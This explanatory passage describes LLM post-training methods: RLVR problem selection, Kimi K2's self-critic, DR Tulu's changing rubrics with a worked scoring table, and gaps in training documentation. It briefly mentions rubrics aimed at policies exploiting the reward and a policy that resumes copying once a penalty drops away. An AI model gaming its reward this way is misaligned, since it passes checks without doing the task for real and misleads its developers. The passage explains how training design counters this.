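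The researchers chose the RLVR problems in advance, based on how well the starting model solved them. Such a selection can also become outdated as the model improves. If GRPO samples a group of eight solutions to each problem, and the model solves a problem half the time, all eight have the same result in less than 1% of groups. Once the model solves it 95% of the time, all eight are correct in about 66% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal.

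### Kimi K2: a critic that trains alongside the policy

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses automatic checks for mathematics, programming and similar tasks. These checks cannot grade a poem, so for more subjective tasks the model judges its own responses. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes two processes that run during reinforcement learning:

- The policy answers an open-ended prompt several times. A critic, which is also K2, compares the responses in pairs and ranks them using a set of rubrics. Some rubrics describe the general qualities that Moonshot wants, some target known ways of exploiting the reward, and people write others for particular kinds of prompt.
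- The policy also answers prompts that have checkable answers. The results of those checks go into updating the critic.

Suppose the policy writes two solutions to 17 × 6, a fluent one that ends in 92 and a clumsy one that ends in 102. If the critic ranks the fluent one higher, the automatic check exposes the mistake and the critic can learn from it. The solutions come from the current policy, so the critic keeps training on the policy's latest mistakes. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models had no such outside correction.

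The method depends on better judgement in mathematics carrying over to other tasks. A critic trained to give fluent but wrong arithmetic a low score may also score invented quotations lower. But training on arithmetic would not directly correct a critic that scored invented quotations highly. Moonshot's researchers claim that the critic's judgement on subjective tasks improves, but their account of the method does not compare the critic with a frozen one. The clearest test would be to train one policy with each critic and ask people to compare the policies' responses to open-ended prompts.

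Kimi K2's training also kept some fixed targets. The developers mixed hand-picked, high-quality examples into reinforcement learning so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them.

### DR Tulu: rubrics that change with the responses

DR Tulu is an 8B model that searches for information and writes long reports with citations. Reports like these have no single correct answer, so a language model grades them against a rubric. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revise that rubric throughout training.

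Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each prompt and writes a few criteria that stay in place for the whole run. At every training step, the policy writes several reports. GPT-4.1 compares them, along with the searches behind them, and proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful content that only some reports include, and negative ones penalise bad habits. GPT-4.1-mini then judges how well each report meets each criterion, with a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The report's score is

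$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the mark for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, which is negative for bad habits.

#### One revision, step by step

Suppose the prompt asks for a report on why the sky is blue, and the only criterion so far is that the report explains how air scatters blue light more than red. The policy writes four reports that all do this, so they all score 1 and GRPO has no score differences to learn from.

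Report A explains why the sky looks blue and not violet, although air scatters violet light even more. Report B mentions this briefly, and report D copies whole paragraphs from a website. Based on these differences, GPT-4.1 adds a positive criterion for explaining why the sky doesn't look violet (weight 1) and a negative criterion for copying (weight −1).

| Report | Scattering | Violet | Copying | Old score | New score | Advantage |
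|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | −1.52 |

For example, report D's new score is $(1 + 0 - 1)/2 = 0$. Training now makes reports like A more likely and reports like D less likely. None of the reports has changed, but C's reward has dropped from 1 to 0.5 because the policy has produced better ones. The average reward can therefore stay flat while the reports improve.

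To keep the rubric short, Shao and colleagues remove any added criterion on which every report gets the same mark. They rank the rest by the standard deviation of their marks and keep only the top few. Here the standard deviation is 0.41 for the violet criterion and 0.43 for the copying criterion, so the copying criterion would stay if there were room for only one.

This rule keeps the criteria that best separate the current reports, which are not always the most important ones. It also drops the copying criterion once the policy stops copying. If the policy starts again, nothing in the rubric penalises it until GPT-4.1 detects the copying. Making the most important bans permanent would prevent this.

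#### How much the changing rubrics add

Training with only the initial rubrics produced average scores up to two points lower than training with revised rubrics, and the gap grew over time. Over the full run, reinforcement learning raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6. The two comparisons use different benchmarks and lengths of training, but they suggest that most of the improvement would have come without revising the rubrics.

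Giving the rubric writer, GPT-4.1, search results at the start also improved the scores. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, the average was 56.7 with search results and 55.6 without them. One general rubric for all prompts gave 54.8, about the same as the 54.7 before training.

The judge did not have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained DR Tulu from. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. A stronger model had still helped earlier, when GPT-5 wrote the 16,000 SFT examples.

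### What the reports leave out

The faster a cycle runs, the less often people judge the responses themselves.

| Model | What changes | How often | Main judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SFT responses and reward models | Five versions, with new comparisons every week | Annotators and reward models |
| Llama 3 | SFT responses, preference pairs and reward model | Six rounds | Annotators, a reward model and earlier Llama models |
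| CharacterFlywheel | Prompts, SFT responses and reward models | 15 versions in 16 months | Annotators, reward models and users |
| Olmo 3 | The policy's solutions in RLVR | Throughout RLVR | Automatic checks |
| Kimi K2 | The policy's responses and the critic | Throughout reinforcement learning | The critic and automatic checks |
| DR Tulu | The policy's reports and the rubrics | Every training step | Language models |

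It is hard to tell how much any one change contributed. Each round of Llama 3 brought new prompts, new comparisons, a new reward model and a new mix of SFT data. In CharacterFlywheel, the ninth version also let characters create images on request, which raised the share of people using them by 1.7%. Nie and colleagues say that the model updates do not explain all of the product's growth.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement, but this success rate can also mislead because it counts only versions that had already passed a series of internal tests. The reports of Llama 2's trouble with rhymes and of the failed twelfth version are valuable partly because developers seldom describe such failures.

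Documentation can have gaps even when a company releases the model itself, and developers of closed models usually publish even less about their training. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how Meta combined its own preference data with public datasets for Llama 2, but found no related information in follow-up work. The Llama 3 report does explain how Meta used its newer preference comparisons, so the gap may concern the public datasets.

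Even unusually open projects can be hard to repeat. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun the post-training of OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor. The Allen Institute had published its training commands but not the logged settings or the exact code version for its RLVR runs. The experiment names gave learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while the commands used $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The researchers followed the commands but could not confirm that the original runs had used them.
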